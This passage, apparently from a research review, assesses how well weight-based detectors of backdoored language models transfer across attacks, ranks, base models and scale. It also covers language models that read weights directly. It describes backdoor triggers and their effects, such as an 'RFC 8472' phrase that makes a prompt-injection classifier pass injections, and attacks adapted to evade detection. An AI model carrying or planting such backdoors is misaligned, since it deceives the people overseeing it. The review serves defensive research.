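| Sentence structure | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.993 | 0.460 |
| Biblical style | 0.989 | 0.884 | 0.989 | 0.602 |
| Average AUROC | 0.944 | 0.840 | 0.963 | 0.468 |

Pitzalis and colleagues conclude that Z-PEFT performs best, but their comparison put both rival methods at a disadvantage. They limited PEFTGuard to 24 hours of training. Each adapter takes up about 4 gigabytes in PEFTGuard's format, and the 850 training adapters did not fit in memory together, so the program spent much of its time loading files and completed fewer than three passes over the data. The stronger version of PEFTGuard averages the parameters of three classifiers, trained with an extra objective that groups adapters by label, and its average AUROC is higher than Z-PEFT's. The two papers' experiments may differ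 in other ways, so this doesn't prove that PEFTGuard is better. Z-PEFT's clearest advantage is speed, since its whole training procedure took 31 minutes.

The last column is for the early version of the detector by Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which uses five statistics from layer 21. They designed it for adapters that change only layer 21, so it examined the only layer that could contain evidence. The AG News adapters in PADBench change every layer, but only the query and value matrices. On three of the attacks, the detector's AUROC was between 0.41 and 0.64 even when it had trained on the same attack. Its failure on unseen attacks is therefore weak evidence about transfer, because it had not learned to detect the familiar ones. Pitzalis and colleagues did not test the later version, which has 20 features.

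When Z-PEFT was trained on a much broader mixture of datasets, adapter types and ranks, its AUROC on unseen AG News attacks ranged from 0.88 to 0.998. Its AUROC was only 0.635 on the Alpaca attack, which makes the model produce toxic text when a prompt contains the word "SolidGoldMagikarp". The training mixture included another attack that produces toxic text, triggered by a sentence about Manchester United, but this did not help much.

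The broad mixture may even have hurt performance. Z-PEFT's AUROC at rank 256 was 0.9999 when it was trained only on other ranks of the Manchester United attack, but 0.887 when it was trained on the broad mixture, which also left out rank 256. Horwitz and colleagues saw a similar drop when they added models from unrelated families to a training set.

### Rankings that transfer without their thresholds

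AUROC can make transfer look better than it would be for an auditor with one model. Sun and colleagues trained PEFTGuard on the fixed-sentence attack and tested it on the biblical-style attack. The AUROC was 0.965, but the accuracy was only 64% because the threshold from training did not suit the new scores. In 11 of their 12 tests of transfer from one attack to another, accuracy was below 65%, while AUROC ranged from 0.66 to 0.97. Averaging three classifiers helped particularly with the threshold problem. For the unseen sentence-structure attack, it raised accuracy from 68% to 91%, while AUROC rose only from 0.972 to 0.993.

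The same thing happens with a detector that is simple enough for us to see why. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, fine-tuned the small language model Qwen 2.5 1.5B to recognise prompt injections, inputs that try to hijack a model with their own instructions. A backdoored adapter labels an injection "benign" if it begins with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a citation of an internet standard. Adding 25 poisoned examples to 546 clean ones was enough to make the trigger work every time.

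Lelle's weight detector involves no trained classifier. For each of the 196 matrices that an adapter changes, it computes

xᵢ = ‖ΔWᵢ‖_F / √(d_in · d_out),

where d_in and d_out are the matrix's dimensions. This is the typical size of an entry in the update. The score is the standard deviation of the 196 values, so it is high when the adapter changes some matrices much more than others. Lelle set the threshold at the highest score among four clean rank-16 adapters, 10.52 × 10⁻⁵, and then applied it to adapters of other ranks.

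| Rank | Clean scores (× 10⁻⁵) | Poisoned scores (× 10⁻⁵) | AUROC | Flagged at the rank-16 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 7.75–8.13 | 8.29–8.55 | 1.000 | 0 of 3 clean, 0 of 3 poisoned |
| 16 | 10.24–10.52 | 10.62–11.19 | 1.000 | 0 of 4 clean, 30 of 30 poisoned |
| 32 | 12.55–12.81 | 13.04–13.43 | 1.000 | 3 of 3 clean, 3 of 3 poisoned |

Every backdoored adapter scores higher than every clean adapter of the same rank. But the threshold for rank 16 misses every backdoor at rank 8 and flags every clean adapter at rank 32, because increasing the rank raises the score more than poisoning does. Lelle points out that a published adapter normally comes with a file stating its rank, so an auditor can pick the right threshold. A full-parameter update to a frontier model has no adapter rank, so an auditor can't pick a threshold this way.

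### Which claims concern a new base model

Researchers who report that a detector "works across base models" may have run either of two experiments. They may have trained a new detector for each base and found that the method succeeded every time, or they may have trained a detector on base A and applied it to base B. Only the second experiment is relevant to an auditor who has no labelled models for the target's base.

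| Study | New detector for each base | Detector from one base, tested on another |
|---|---|---|
| Pitzalis and colleagues | AUROC 0.991–1.000 on five bases | Not tested |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | AUROC 1.000 on three bases | Not tested |
| Sun and colleagues | AUROC 1.000 on seven bases | Not tested |
| Lelle, weight statistic | AUROC 1.000 on Llama 3.2 1B with a different statistic; at most 0.70 on Qwen 2.5 7B | AUROC 0.645 from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to 7B; 0.556 from Qwen 2.5 1.5B to Llama 3.2 1B |

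Pitzalis and colleagues tested Z-PEFT on five architectures, drawing each architecture's test adapters from configurations represented in training. The results support their statement that the method "is not tied to a single model family", but they don't test transfer to configurations absent from training. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found a detectable signature in each of the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They describe the experiment as a test of whether the signature transfers across architectures, but it doesn't show that the signatures are the same. The tests of PEFTGuard on new ranks, adapter methods and attacks all used the same base model, Llama-2-7B.

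Sun and colleagues tried to make one classifier work across different base models by shrinking all the updates to a common size. They report strong performance but give no figures, and they say that detection on unknown base models needs further study.

### Why a detector is tied to its base

Z-PEFT joins the statistics of all heads into one list, ordered by layer, then matrix, then head, and each position in the list has its own coefficient. The classifier can therefore learn, for example, that a low stable rank matters more in one head than in another, but the coefficients are specific to one architecture.

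Suppose the order within each layer is query, value, sum, and all counting starts from zero. For a model with H heads per layer, the 16 statistics for layer l, matrix p and head h begin at position

16 × ((3l + p) × H + h).

In Llama-2-7B, which has 32 heads per layer, the statistics for head 5 of the value matrix in layer 10 begin at position 15,952. In Llama-2-13B, which has 40 heads per layer, that position belongs to head 37 of the query matrix in layer 8. The larger model also has 40 layers, so its list has 76,800 numbers, but the classifier has coefficients for only 49,152 of them.

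Matching sizes would not be enough for a detector to transfer between base models. Qwen1.5-7B has the same number of layers and heads and the same width as Llama-2-7B, so a Z-PEFT detector for one could be run on adapters for the other. But similar heads can end up in different places after separate pretraining runs, so head 5 in one model has no special relation to head 5 in the other. The detector also relies on features spread across many locations. When Pitzalis and colleagues grouped the features by layer, matrix, head and statistic, the most important 10% of groups accounted for only about 55% of the total effect on the scores.

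PADBench has 250 clean and 250 backdoored adapters for both the Llama and the Qwen model, and the attack and rank are the same for both. A researcher could therefore train Z-PEFT or PEFTGuard on the Llama adapters and test it on the Qwen ones without changing any code. Neither paper reports such a test.

The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues would be even easier to transfer, since its 20 features have the same names in every transformer. But their analysis gives reason to expect problems, because the most informative statistic was energy concentration for Qwen, kurtosis for Llama and spectral entropy for Gemma. They also note that whether high or low values of a statistic indicate a backdoor can change between models, so they report the higher of each statistic's AUROC and 1 minus its AUROC. If high kurtosis indicates a backdoor in one family and low kurtosis does in another,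 a transferred detector could rank adapters in reverse, as happened with AdaLoRA.

### The same poison on a different base

Lelle's experiments suggest why a backdoor's trace might change between bases. Lelle trained Llama 3.2 1B with the same clean data, trigger and number of poisoned examples as Qwen 2.5 1.5B, but the two models learned different backdoors. Qwen's backdoor reacted to "RFC". New RFC citations set it off 92% of the time, but similar citations of other authorities did so only 20% of the time. In the two Llama adapters where the attack worked reliably, the backdoor reacted to the opening word "per". The nonsense phrase "perfunctory effervescent loquacity" set it off 85% to 90% of the time, because the tokenizer splits "perfunctory" into pieces that begin with "per".

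Poisoning also changed the weights of Qwen and Llama differently. In Qwen, it made the sizes of the updates more uneven across matrices, which is what Lelle's statistic measures. In Llama, it raised the average size instead, so the AUROC of Lelle's statistic fell to 0.556 there, while the average size separated the two groups perfectly. Lelle hypothesizes that a narrow trigger may concentrate the change in a few matrices and a broad one may spread it out.

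The perfect separation on Llama is weak evidence because it comes from only three clean and three poisoned adapters. A statistic unrelated to poisoning would rank all the poisoned adapters above all the clean ones by chance one time in 20, and Lelle compared ten statistics on these six adapters. The highest clean average was also only 1.1% below the lowest poisoned one.

The populations also differ in which matrices the adapters change. On both Qwen models and on Llama, poisoning on average enlarged the updates to the feed-forward matrices more than those to the attention matrices. Lelle also ran a poisoned Qwen 1.5B adapter on prompts with the trigger while replacing some of its internal outputs with those of a clean adapter. Replacing the output of one feed-forward matrix in four middle-to-late layers cut the attack's success rate from 73% to 3%. Replacing the value matrix's output never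 brought the rate below 47%. PADBench contains only attention updates, mostly to the query and value matrices, and Pitzalis and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not extend to adapters that change other matrices.

### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

Lelle also repeated the experiment on a larger model, Qwen 2.5 7B, with four clean adapters and 19 poisoned ones. None of the other studies tested a backdoor detector designed on a small language model on a larger one.

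| | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean scores (× 10⁻⁵) | 10.24–10.52 | 5.78–6.32 |
| Average increase from poisoning (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.46 | 0.05 |
| Standard deviation of clean scores (× 10⁻⁵) | 0.11 | 0.21 |
| Signal-to-noise ratio | 4.2 | 0.26 |
| AUROC | 1.000 | 0.645 |

Every 7B adapter, clean or poisoned, scored below 6.5 × 10⁻⁵, so all of them would have been classified as clean under the small model's threshold of 10.52 × 10⁻⁵. A new threshold wouldn't have fully separated the clean adapters from the poisoned ones, because their scores overlapped. Lelle tried 19 statistics on the 7B adapters, and none had an AUROC above 0.70.

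With 15 poisoned examples, the 7B backdoors worked 96% of the time, yet those adapters had the same average score as the clean ones, so weak attacks do not explain the result. Most of the variation came from the random seed, which sets an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. Poisoned adapters with seed 1 scored at most 6.00 × 10⁻⁵, however many poisoned examples they were trained on, while those with seed 42 scored at least 6.23 × 10⁻⁵. Seed 42 accounted for nine of the 19 poisoned adapters but only one of the four clean ones, so even the AUROC of 0.645 may overstate the effect of poisoning.

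The 1.5B model needed about 23 poisoned examples to learn a reliable backdoor, while the 7B model needed only 15. If larger models also need a smaller weight change to learn the same backdoor, a detector that measures the size of that change will get a weaker signal.

Lelle's failure on 7B models concerns single summary numbers, and other methods can still detect backdoors in models of that size. Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard did so almost perfectly on Llama-2-7B, with far more features, hundreds of labelled adapters for that base, and mostly adapters of much higher rank.

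Lelle also built a detector that runs the model. It puts each of about 40 phrases in front of known injections and checks whether any phrase makes the model answer "benign" unusually often. With its threshold from Qwen 1.5B unchanged, it correctly classified all 11 adapters on the two other bases, though only two of the adapters were clean. An attack's success rate means the same thing on every base, an advantage over a weight statistic. But the detector depends on guessing a phrase close to the trigger. On Qwen 1.5B, it missed some backdoors when none of the phrases mentioned an RFC.

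### A claim of transfer between image models

One study, *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026), claims that a weight-based detector generalises across base models, but it concerns image generators. Without generating any images, the detector looks for adapters trained to produce child sexual abuse material. It uses u₁, the top left-singular vector of an adapter's updates, as a fingerprint of the strongest change the adapter learned. The study uses the age of the people in the training images as a harmless stand-in for the illegal material. It reports that u₁ identifies what an adapter was trained on and leads the detector to abstain on unrelated harmless content. The signal also remained detectable after added noise, rescaling and lower numerical precision.

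The subject of an image adapter's training data is probably easier to detect than a backdoor, because the subject shapes most of what the adapter does. A backdoor may be a small part of a weight update and need not lie along the update's strongest direction.

### How far the tests are from frontier scale

Developers of closed frontier models rarely publish the models' sizes. Among open models, DeepSeek's R1 has 671 billion parameters and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 has about a trillion. The table uses a trillion parameters as the reference size.

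| Study | Largest model | Times smaller than a trillion parameters | Trained small, tested large? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kabra and colleagues | 2,000 parameters | 500 million | No |
| Wolanowsky and colleagues | 5 million | 200,000 | No |
| Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues | 3 billion | 330 | No |
| Lelle | 7 billion | 140 | Yes, from 1.5 billion to 7 billion |
| Sun and colleagues | 13 billion | 77 | No |
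| Pitzalis and colleagues | 13 billion | 77 | No |
| Shenoy and colleagues | 70 billion | 14 | No, a new introspector for each base |
| De Schamphelaere and colleagues | 70 billion | 14 | No, a new interpreter for each base |

The 13-billion-parameter results are all closed-world, and the held-out-condition tests of Z-PEFT and PEFTGuard used models of at most 7 billion parameters. Some graph encoders trained on narrow networks have worked on wider ones, but those were small image networks and the task was not backdoor detection. For language models, the evidence on scale is limited to one model family, one trigger and a fivefold increase in size, and the weight statistic failed in that case.

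### A test of transfer across bases and scales

A better experiment would not need a frontier model, because several open model families come in a wide range of sizes. Researchers could train one detector on small models from two families and test it on four groups.

| Training bases: Qwen 2.5 (0.5B, 1.5B, 3B) and Llama 3.2 (1B, 3B) | What is new to the detector |
|---|---|
| New adapters for the training bases | Nothing, as a control |
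| Gemma 2 2B | The family |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, 14B, 32B and 72B | The scale |
| Gemma 2 9B and 27B | The family and the scale |

Repeating the experiment with each model family left out in turn would make it a leave-one-base-out test. Each run should leave out the whole family, because models that share a developer, training data and design may also share quirks.

The detector needs features with the same length and meaning for every base model. One option is to average each of Z-PEFT's statistics over the heads in a layer, then over the layers in each tenth of the model's depth. This loses the positions of individual heads, which Pitzalis and colleagues consider valuable, but those positions don't correspond across base models. Another option is a graph encoder.

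The experiment could then proceed as follows:

1. For every base, train adapters in pairs, one clean and one poisoned, with the same seed, rank, learning rate and clean data. The seed then cannot give away the label, as it partly could in Lelle's 7B population.
2. Adjust the number of poisoned examples until the backdoors work equally often on every base. With a fixed number, the larger models would have stronger backdoors.
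3. Choose the features, coefficients and threshold using the training bases only.
4. Report the AUROC, true positive rate and false positive rate for each unseen base separately. Nine bases with an AUROC of 1.0 and one with 0.26 would average 0.93, which hides the reversal.
5. Reset the threshold with 99 clean adapters for the unseen base and measure both rates again. An auditor with access to the target's base could do the same.
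6. Train another detector on labelled adapters for the unseen base. If it fails too, the features contain no usable signal there, and the problem is not one of transfer.

Researchers could then repeat the test with fully fine-tuned models in place of adapters, which would bring it closer to the frontier case.

Training 200 adapters for each of 14 base models (the ones in the table, plus Llama 3.1 8B and 70B) would take only about 330 GPU-hours, or $1,000. This assumes 3,200 training examples per adapter, counting repeats, as for Lelle's adapters, and otherwise follows the earlier estimate of the cost of a population. Failed runs and measuring how often each backdoor works would add to the total.

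The number of bases tested limits the evidence more than the number of adapters does. If a detector makes no false alarms on 100 clean adapters for one base, its false alarm rate on that base is probably below 3%, but that result is not evidence about the next base. If the detector succeeds on ten independently chosen bases, it could still fail on up to 26% of all such bases, at 95% confidence. With three bases, the limit is 63%. The 14 bases above come from only three families, so the evidence would be closer to that of three independent bases than to that of 14. Both percentages also assume that the next base comes from the same pool as the tested ones, which is not true of a frontier model many times larger than any of them.

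## Reading one model's raw weights with a language model

An auditor who has a model's final weights but not those of its base model cannot compute the difference between them. One remaining option is to give the final weights to a language model and ask what is wrong with them. Researchers have either trained a language model for this task or used a general-purpose one without further training.

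### A reader trained on harmless faults

The Weight Oracle of Kabra and colleagues is a fine-tuned version of Qwen 2.5 3B, a small open language model. It answers questions about one kind of toy transformer, which has a single layer and sorts sequences of four tokens into ten classes. The target's weights enter the prompt one row at a time. If w is a row of 8 or 16 numbers from matrix M, the oracle receives the token

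t = Pw + τ_M,

where P is a learned projection to the 2,048 numbers that Qwen uses for each token, and τ_M is a learned label for the matrix. A question in plain English follows, such as whether the network has dead neurons, and the oracle picks an answer from a short fixed list.

The oracle trained on about 4,400 of these networks, some clean and the rest with harmless faults. None had a backdoor. The closest thing to one, according to Kabra and colleagues, was a fault that let a single token pull the network's answer toward one class.

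The oracle scores a target by answering 13 questions. Suspicious answers add to the score and normal ones subtract from it. A typical clean network scored −55.5 and a clearly backdoored one scored +93.5. One backdoored network that the oracle missed scored −56.5, about the same as the typical clean network.

### Four kinds of backdoor

On the main attack, the oracle's AUROC averaged 0.93 over five runs. At the threshold that caught 94% of the backdoored networks, it flagged 20% of the clean ones. The earlier estimate that four out of five alarms would be false is based on these rates. On an even mixture of four attack types, the AUROC was 0.81.

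Kabra and colleagues compared the oracle with two hand-made statistics: the total size of the weights and a measure of the strength of the attention pathway that the main attack uses.

| Attack | Total size | Pathway statistic | Weight Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main attack | 0.410 | 0.927 | 0.889 |
| Version adapted to evade weight statistics | 0.396 | 0.802 | 0.822 |
| Attack through another part of the network | 0.475 | 0.516 | 0.744 |
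| Much fainter version | 0.595 | 0.445 | 0.774 |
| Average AUROC | 0.469 | 0.673 | 0.807 |

The oracle never does very badly, which is an advantage for an auditor who doesn't know what the attacker did, but the pathway statistic did better on the main attack. Elsewhere, Kabra and colleagues report an AUROC of only 0.752 for that statistic and 0.93 for the oracle. The 0.752 is hard to reconcile with the 0.927 in their breakdown by attack.

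It is also unclear whether the task needs a language model. Kabra and colleagues did not train a smaller classifier on the same harmless faults. They did fit linear classifiers to the oracle's activations, and these already reached an AUROC of 0.88 in the early layers, compared with 0.93 in the last layers.

The oracle still needs a population of networks with the target's architecture. For a frontier model, an auditor could make part of that population without further training. Several of the faults, such as dead neurons, added noise and enlarged weights, are edits to a finished network, so the auditor could make hundreds of faulty versions of one clean model. But the oracle would not learn from these versions how much clean models differ from one another.

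### Recognising a trace without working out the function

Kabra and colleagues first tried to teach Qwen to carry out a target's whole computation from its weights. When Qwen had to compute the feed-forward block in one step, its accuracy stalled at 45%. A classifier given only the block's input scored 45.1%, so Qwen had evidently learned to predict from the input alone. They then split the computation into five steps and had Qwen do only the matrix multiplications, leaving the rest to ordinary code. Accuracy on new networks rose to 99%.

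Starting the oracle with the projection P and the matrix labels τ_M learned for simulation lowered its AUROC on the mixed attacks from 0.81 to 0.73. AUROC improved to 0.974 on the main attack but fell to 0.496, about chance, on the faint one. Kabra and colleagues acknowledge that the oracle detects statistical traces that accompany backdoors, not the backdoor mechanism itself.

### Over a million tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model

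The oracle's targets have about 2,000 parameters each. Each token represents a row of at least eight numbers, so a target takes up at most about 250 tokens. Llama-2-7B would take up far more in the same format, even without its embeddings (the tables that map tokens to lists of numbers).

| Matrices in one layer of Llama-2-7B | Rows |
|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output | 4 × 4,096 = 16,384 |
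| Two feed-forward matrices that widen the signal | 2 × 11,008 = 22,016 |
| Feed-forward matrix that narrows it again | 4,096 |
| Total | 42,496 |

The 32 layers together would take 1,359,872 tokens, and the input and output embeddings would add 64,000. Qwen 2.5 3B accepts about 32,000 tokens, so the weights would be about 40 times its limit.

The number of rows grows more slowly than the number of parameters because larger models also have longer rows. Llama 3.3 70B has ten times as many parameters as Llama-2-7B but only about five times as many rows, 6.7 million. However, longer rows can lose information when they are projected. A linear projection from 8 numbers to 2,048 can preserve everything, but one from 4,096 numbers to 2,048 sends at least 2,048 independent directions to zero. If a backdoor changed a row only along those directions, the oracle would receive the same token as before.

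Kabra and colleagues expect this format to become impractical beyond a few million parameters. They suggest compressing the weights, but nobody has tested whether the traces of a backdoor would survive compression. LoRAcles keep their input short by decomposing an adapter and taking only its strongest directions, but the WeightWatch monitor gave erratic results with the same decomposition of raw weights.

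### Weight-space programming

On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology claimed in a blog post that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, can read and write the weights of small networks without special training. They call this weight-space programming. In one example, Astra was given only a description of a small network's inputs and a list of its weights, and it named the game the network had learned to play. According to Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains*, the networks in the post were thousands of times smaller than Astra. Fazl Barez, an Oxford researcher who took no part in the work, told the newspaper that the ability probably came from training on earlier experiments by people.

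Astra failed at the task in the post that most resembles an audit. Takehi and colleagues gave it two copies of a 270-million-parameter language model, one of which had learned to agree with its user, and Astra could not tell from the weights which copy that was. Ahmed (2026) notes in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* that Astra succeeded only when it could inspect the models' attention patterns.

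In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated the main experiments over three days at the Alan Turing Institute. Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, a model from Anthropic, each named the right game in 12 of 12 attempts. Both fell to chance when the weights within each matrix were shuffled, so they had not been guessing from the prompt alone.

Goworek and colleagues also report other researchers' objections. Matthew Honnibal pointed out that only three of the original experiments used raw weights alone, and that Astra could run Python code in every experiment on a language model. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, considered the work just traditional interpretability research, done surprisingly well.

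### A line-up of two

For their own auditing test, Goworek and colleagues trained small Olmo 3 models with 190 million parameters. A poisoned model produced gibberish whenever a certain keyword appeared. They put the weights of one clean and one poisoned model in a folder as plain text, told Astra that one was poisoned, and asked which. Astra could open files but not run code. They repeated the test with pairs of adapters for another small model.

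| What was wrong with the bad model | What Astra could compare it with | Correct | Chance of doing as well by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poison mixed in throughout training | A clean model from a separate training run | 10 of 10 | 0.1% |
| Poison added by later fine-tuning | The clean model it came from | 7 of 10 | 17% |
| Adapter with a malicious persona | A harmless adapter and the base | 23 of 32 | 1% |
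| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | A harmless adapter | 13 of 32 | 89% |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high effort | A harmless adapter | 17 of 32 | 43% |

Astra saw the candidates side by side and knew that exactly one was bad. An auditor with a single frontier model has neither advantage. In a forced choice between a bad model and a clean one, a detector's expected success rate equals its AUROC. Astra's 23 correct answers out of 32 correspond to an AUROC of about 0.72, but they don't give a false alarm rate because Astra never had to decide whether a model on its own was clean. If the auditor had one clean sibling but no guarantee that the target was bad, the smallest possible conformal p-value would be 0.5.

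The last column of the table also makes the results look stronger than they are, because it is calculated as if every run were independent. The ten runs in the first row all involve the same two models, and Astra cited the same evidence each time. The 23 successes come from only four pairs, made from two malicious and two harmless adapters.

In the first test, the evidence was a handful of rare special tokens whose embeddings looked trained in the poisoned model and untouched in the clean one. Astra identified these tokens as the trigger, but Goworek and colleagues think they came from the gibberish, which was drawn from the whole vocabulary. An attack that produced ordinary words would probably not leave this trace. In a frontier model, special tokens would often have trained embeddings anyway, because post-training uses them to mark the parts of a conversation.

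Astra had the fine-tuned model's exact base, which should have helped. But the difference between the two models was small and spread over all the weights, and Astra had no code to subtract one from the other. It usually concluded, wrongly, that the poisoned model had learned to stop writing early. It did not find a trigger or correctly describe the malicious behaviour in any of the tests.

A reader without code can also examine only a small part of a language model. Goworek and colleagues gave the same task to Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller open model, which chose correctly in 23 of the 28 runs it finished on the easiest test. Runs that reached the 300-turn limit had read about 10 million tokens. Even at one token per weight, that would cover only about 5% of a 190-million-parameter model, and a weight written in digits usually takes several tokens. Success therefore depends on choosing which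 weights to read, and embeddings are an obvious place to start.

### One network and a written protocol

Nusrat and Nusrat tested a language model on one network at a time and included healthy networks. Most of their networks had 433 parameters and had learned to screen radiotherapy requests against four written rules. Claude Opus 5.5 received the rules and the network's weights, without tools or a second network for comparison, and had to say whether the network followed the rules.

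| Networks | Number | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One rule silenced, or a threshold shifted | 15 | Flaw named in all 15 |
| Hidden trigger | 3 | Flaw named in 1 |
| Healthy | 5 | 2 cleared normally, 1 cleared tentatively when forced to answer, 1 false alarm, 1 without a verdict |

To check whether the diagnoses came from the weights, Nusrat and Nusrat also gave the model the instructions without the weights. In three attempts, it guessed which rule was most likely to fail but predicted the opposite kind of failure from the one they had planted.

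A simple statistic also found some of these flaws without a language model. When a network ignores a rule, its first-layer weights on that rule's inputs are unusually weak. A statistic based on this found the silenced rule in all 20 networks that had one, including some outside the table. It compares weights within a single network, so it doesn't require sibling networks, but it found none of the triggers.

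In this study, written rules defined what a normal network is, as siblings do elsewhere. Nobody can write down the correct answer to every prompt a frontier model might receive. Where complete rules do exist, an auditor can run the network and check its outputs against them. In this study, that check took 0.4 seconds for 21 networks and separated every flawed network from every healthy one.

The trouble with healthy networks may be part of a wider weakness in reaching negative conclusions. *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) tested language models on 42 tasks with networks of between 2,000 and 7 billion parameters. The best models could read small networks but could not tell an impossible edit from a difficult one.

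### Familiar patterns or computation

Ahmed attributes much of the success at reading weights to familiar datasets and architectures. *Computation, not weight access* (Liu and Yang, 2026) attributes success to the ability to run calculations. The main controls in these studies and in the Turing Institute replication test different explanations.

| Study | Control | Explanation under test | Result |
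|---|---|---|---|
| Goworek and colleagues | Networks for three newly trained games | Recall of known networks | Layout of the board recovered, most rules missed |
| Ahmed | Output classes in a new order | Remembered order of the classes | Groups found, class names wrong |
| Ahmed | Less familiar datasets | Recognition of famous datasets | Usually mistaken for famous ones |
| Liu and Yang | Different weights, same function | Matching patterns of numbers | Same relationships found |
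| Liu and Yang | Calculator with or without the weights | Access to the weights | No measurable difference |

Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters, without class names or tools. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, Claude correctly found that the output layer separates four classes, the vehicles, from the other six, the animals. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to different outputs. Claude found the four in their new places but named them according to the standard order, so its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong.

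The language model also misread an unfamiliar network, a satellite image classifier with 99.57% accuracy. It described the network, with 70% confidence, as a classifier of animal photographs and labelled the output for trees "frog". Ahmed ran most conditions only once and did not use Astra in any of them, but the results suggest that a model can find real structure in the weights and still misdescribe it. An auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody has seen before should expect such errors.

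Goworek and colleagues found a similar gap with Astra. In a network that plays Whac-A-Mole, Astra located all nine holes but did not identify which action hits a mole. A person can also see the hole positions in a simple heatmap of the first-layer weights.

Liu and Yang trained networks on simulated hospital patients and planted relationships between the risk of death and invented laboratory values, so that prior knowledge would not help. Without tools, Astra recovered the planted relationship in all 12 runs on networks of 353 weights, in five of six on networks of 1,217 weights, and in four of six on networks of 3,457. With a tool for running calculations, it succeeded in all 39 runs, on networks of up to 38,401 weights, and raised no false alarms in 21 runs on networks with nothing planted.

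In some of these runs, the tool hid the weights and returned only the network's predictions, and Astra did just as well. Liu and Yang also tested whether Astra depended on the particular weight values. They reordered a small network's hidden units and reversed the signs of all the weights into and out of half of them. The units use the function tanh, and tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so the two reversals cancel. Every weight changed, but Astra reported the same relationships at nearly the same strengths. So at least on networks of 105 weights, Astra was working out the function rather than merely recognising a pattern.

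An auditor has little reason to read weights if predictions alone reveal the hidden behaviour, which depends on how often it appears. One of the planted relationships affected every patient with a laboratory value above 6 on a scale from 0 to 10, or 40% of them, so almost any set of test cases would reveal it. A trigger made of three particular tokens, from a vocabulary of 100,000, would appear at a given position in random text once in 10¹⁵ tries. Liu and Yang planted no triggers, but Nusrat and Nusrat planted three. Reading the weights found one of these, and black-box testing found a different one, with a claimed range 4.5 times too wide.
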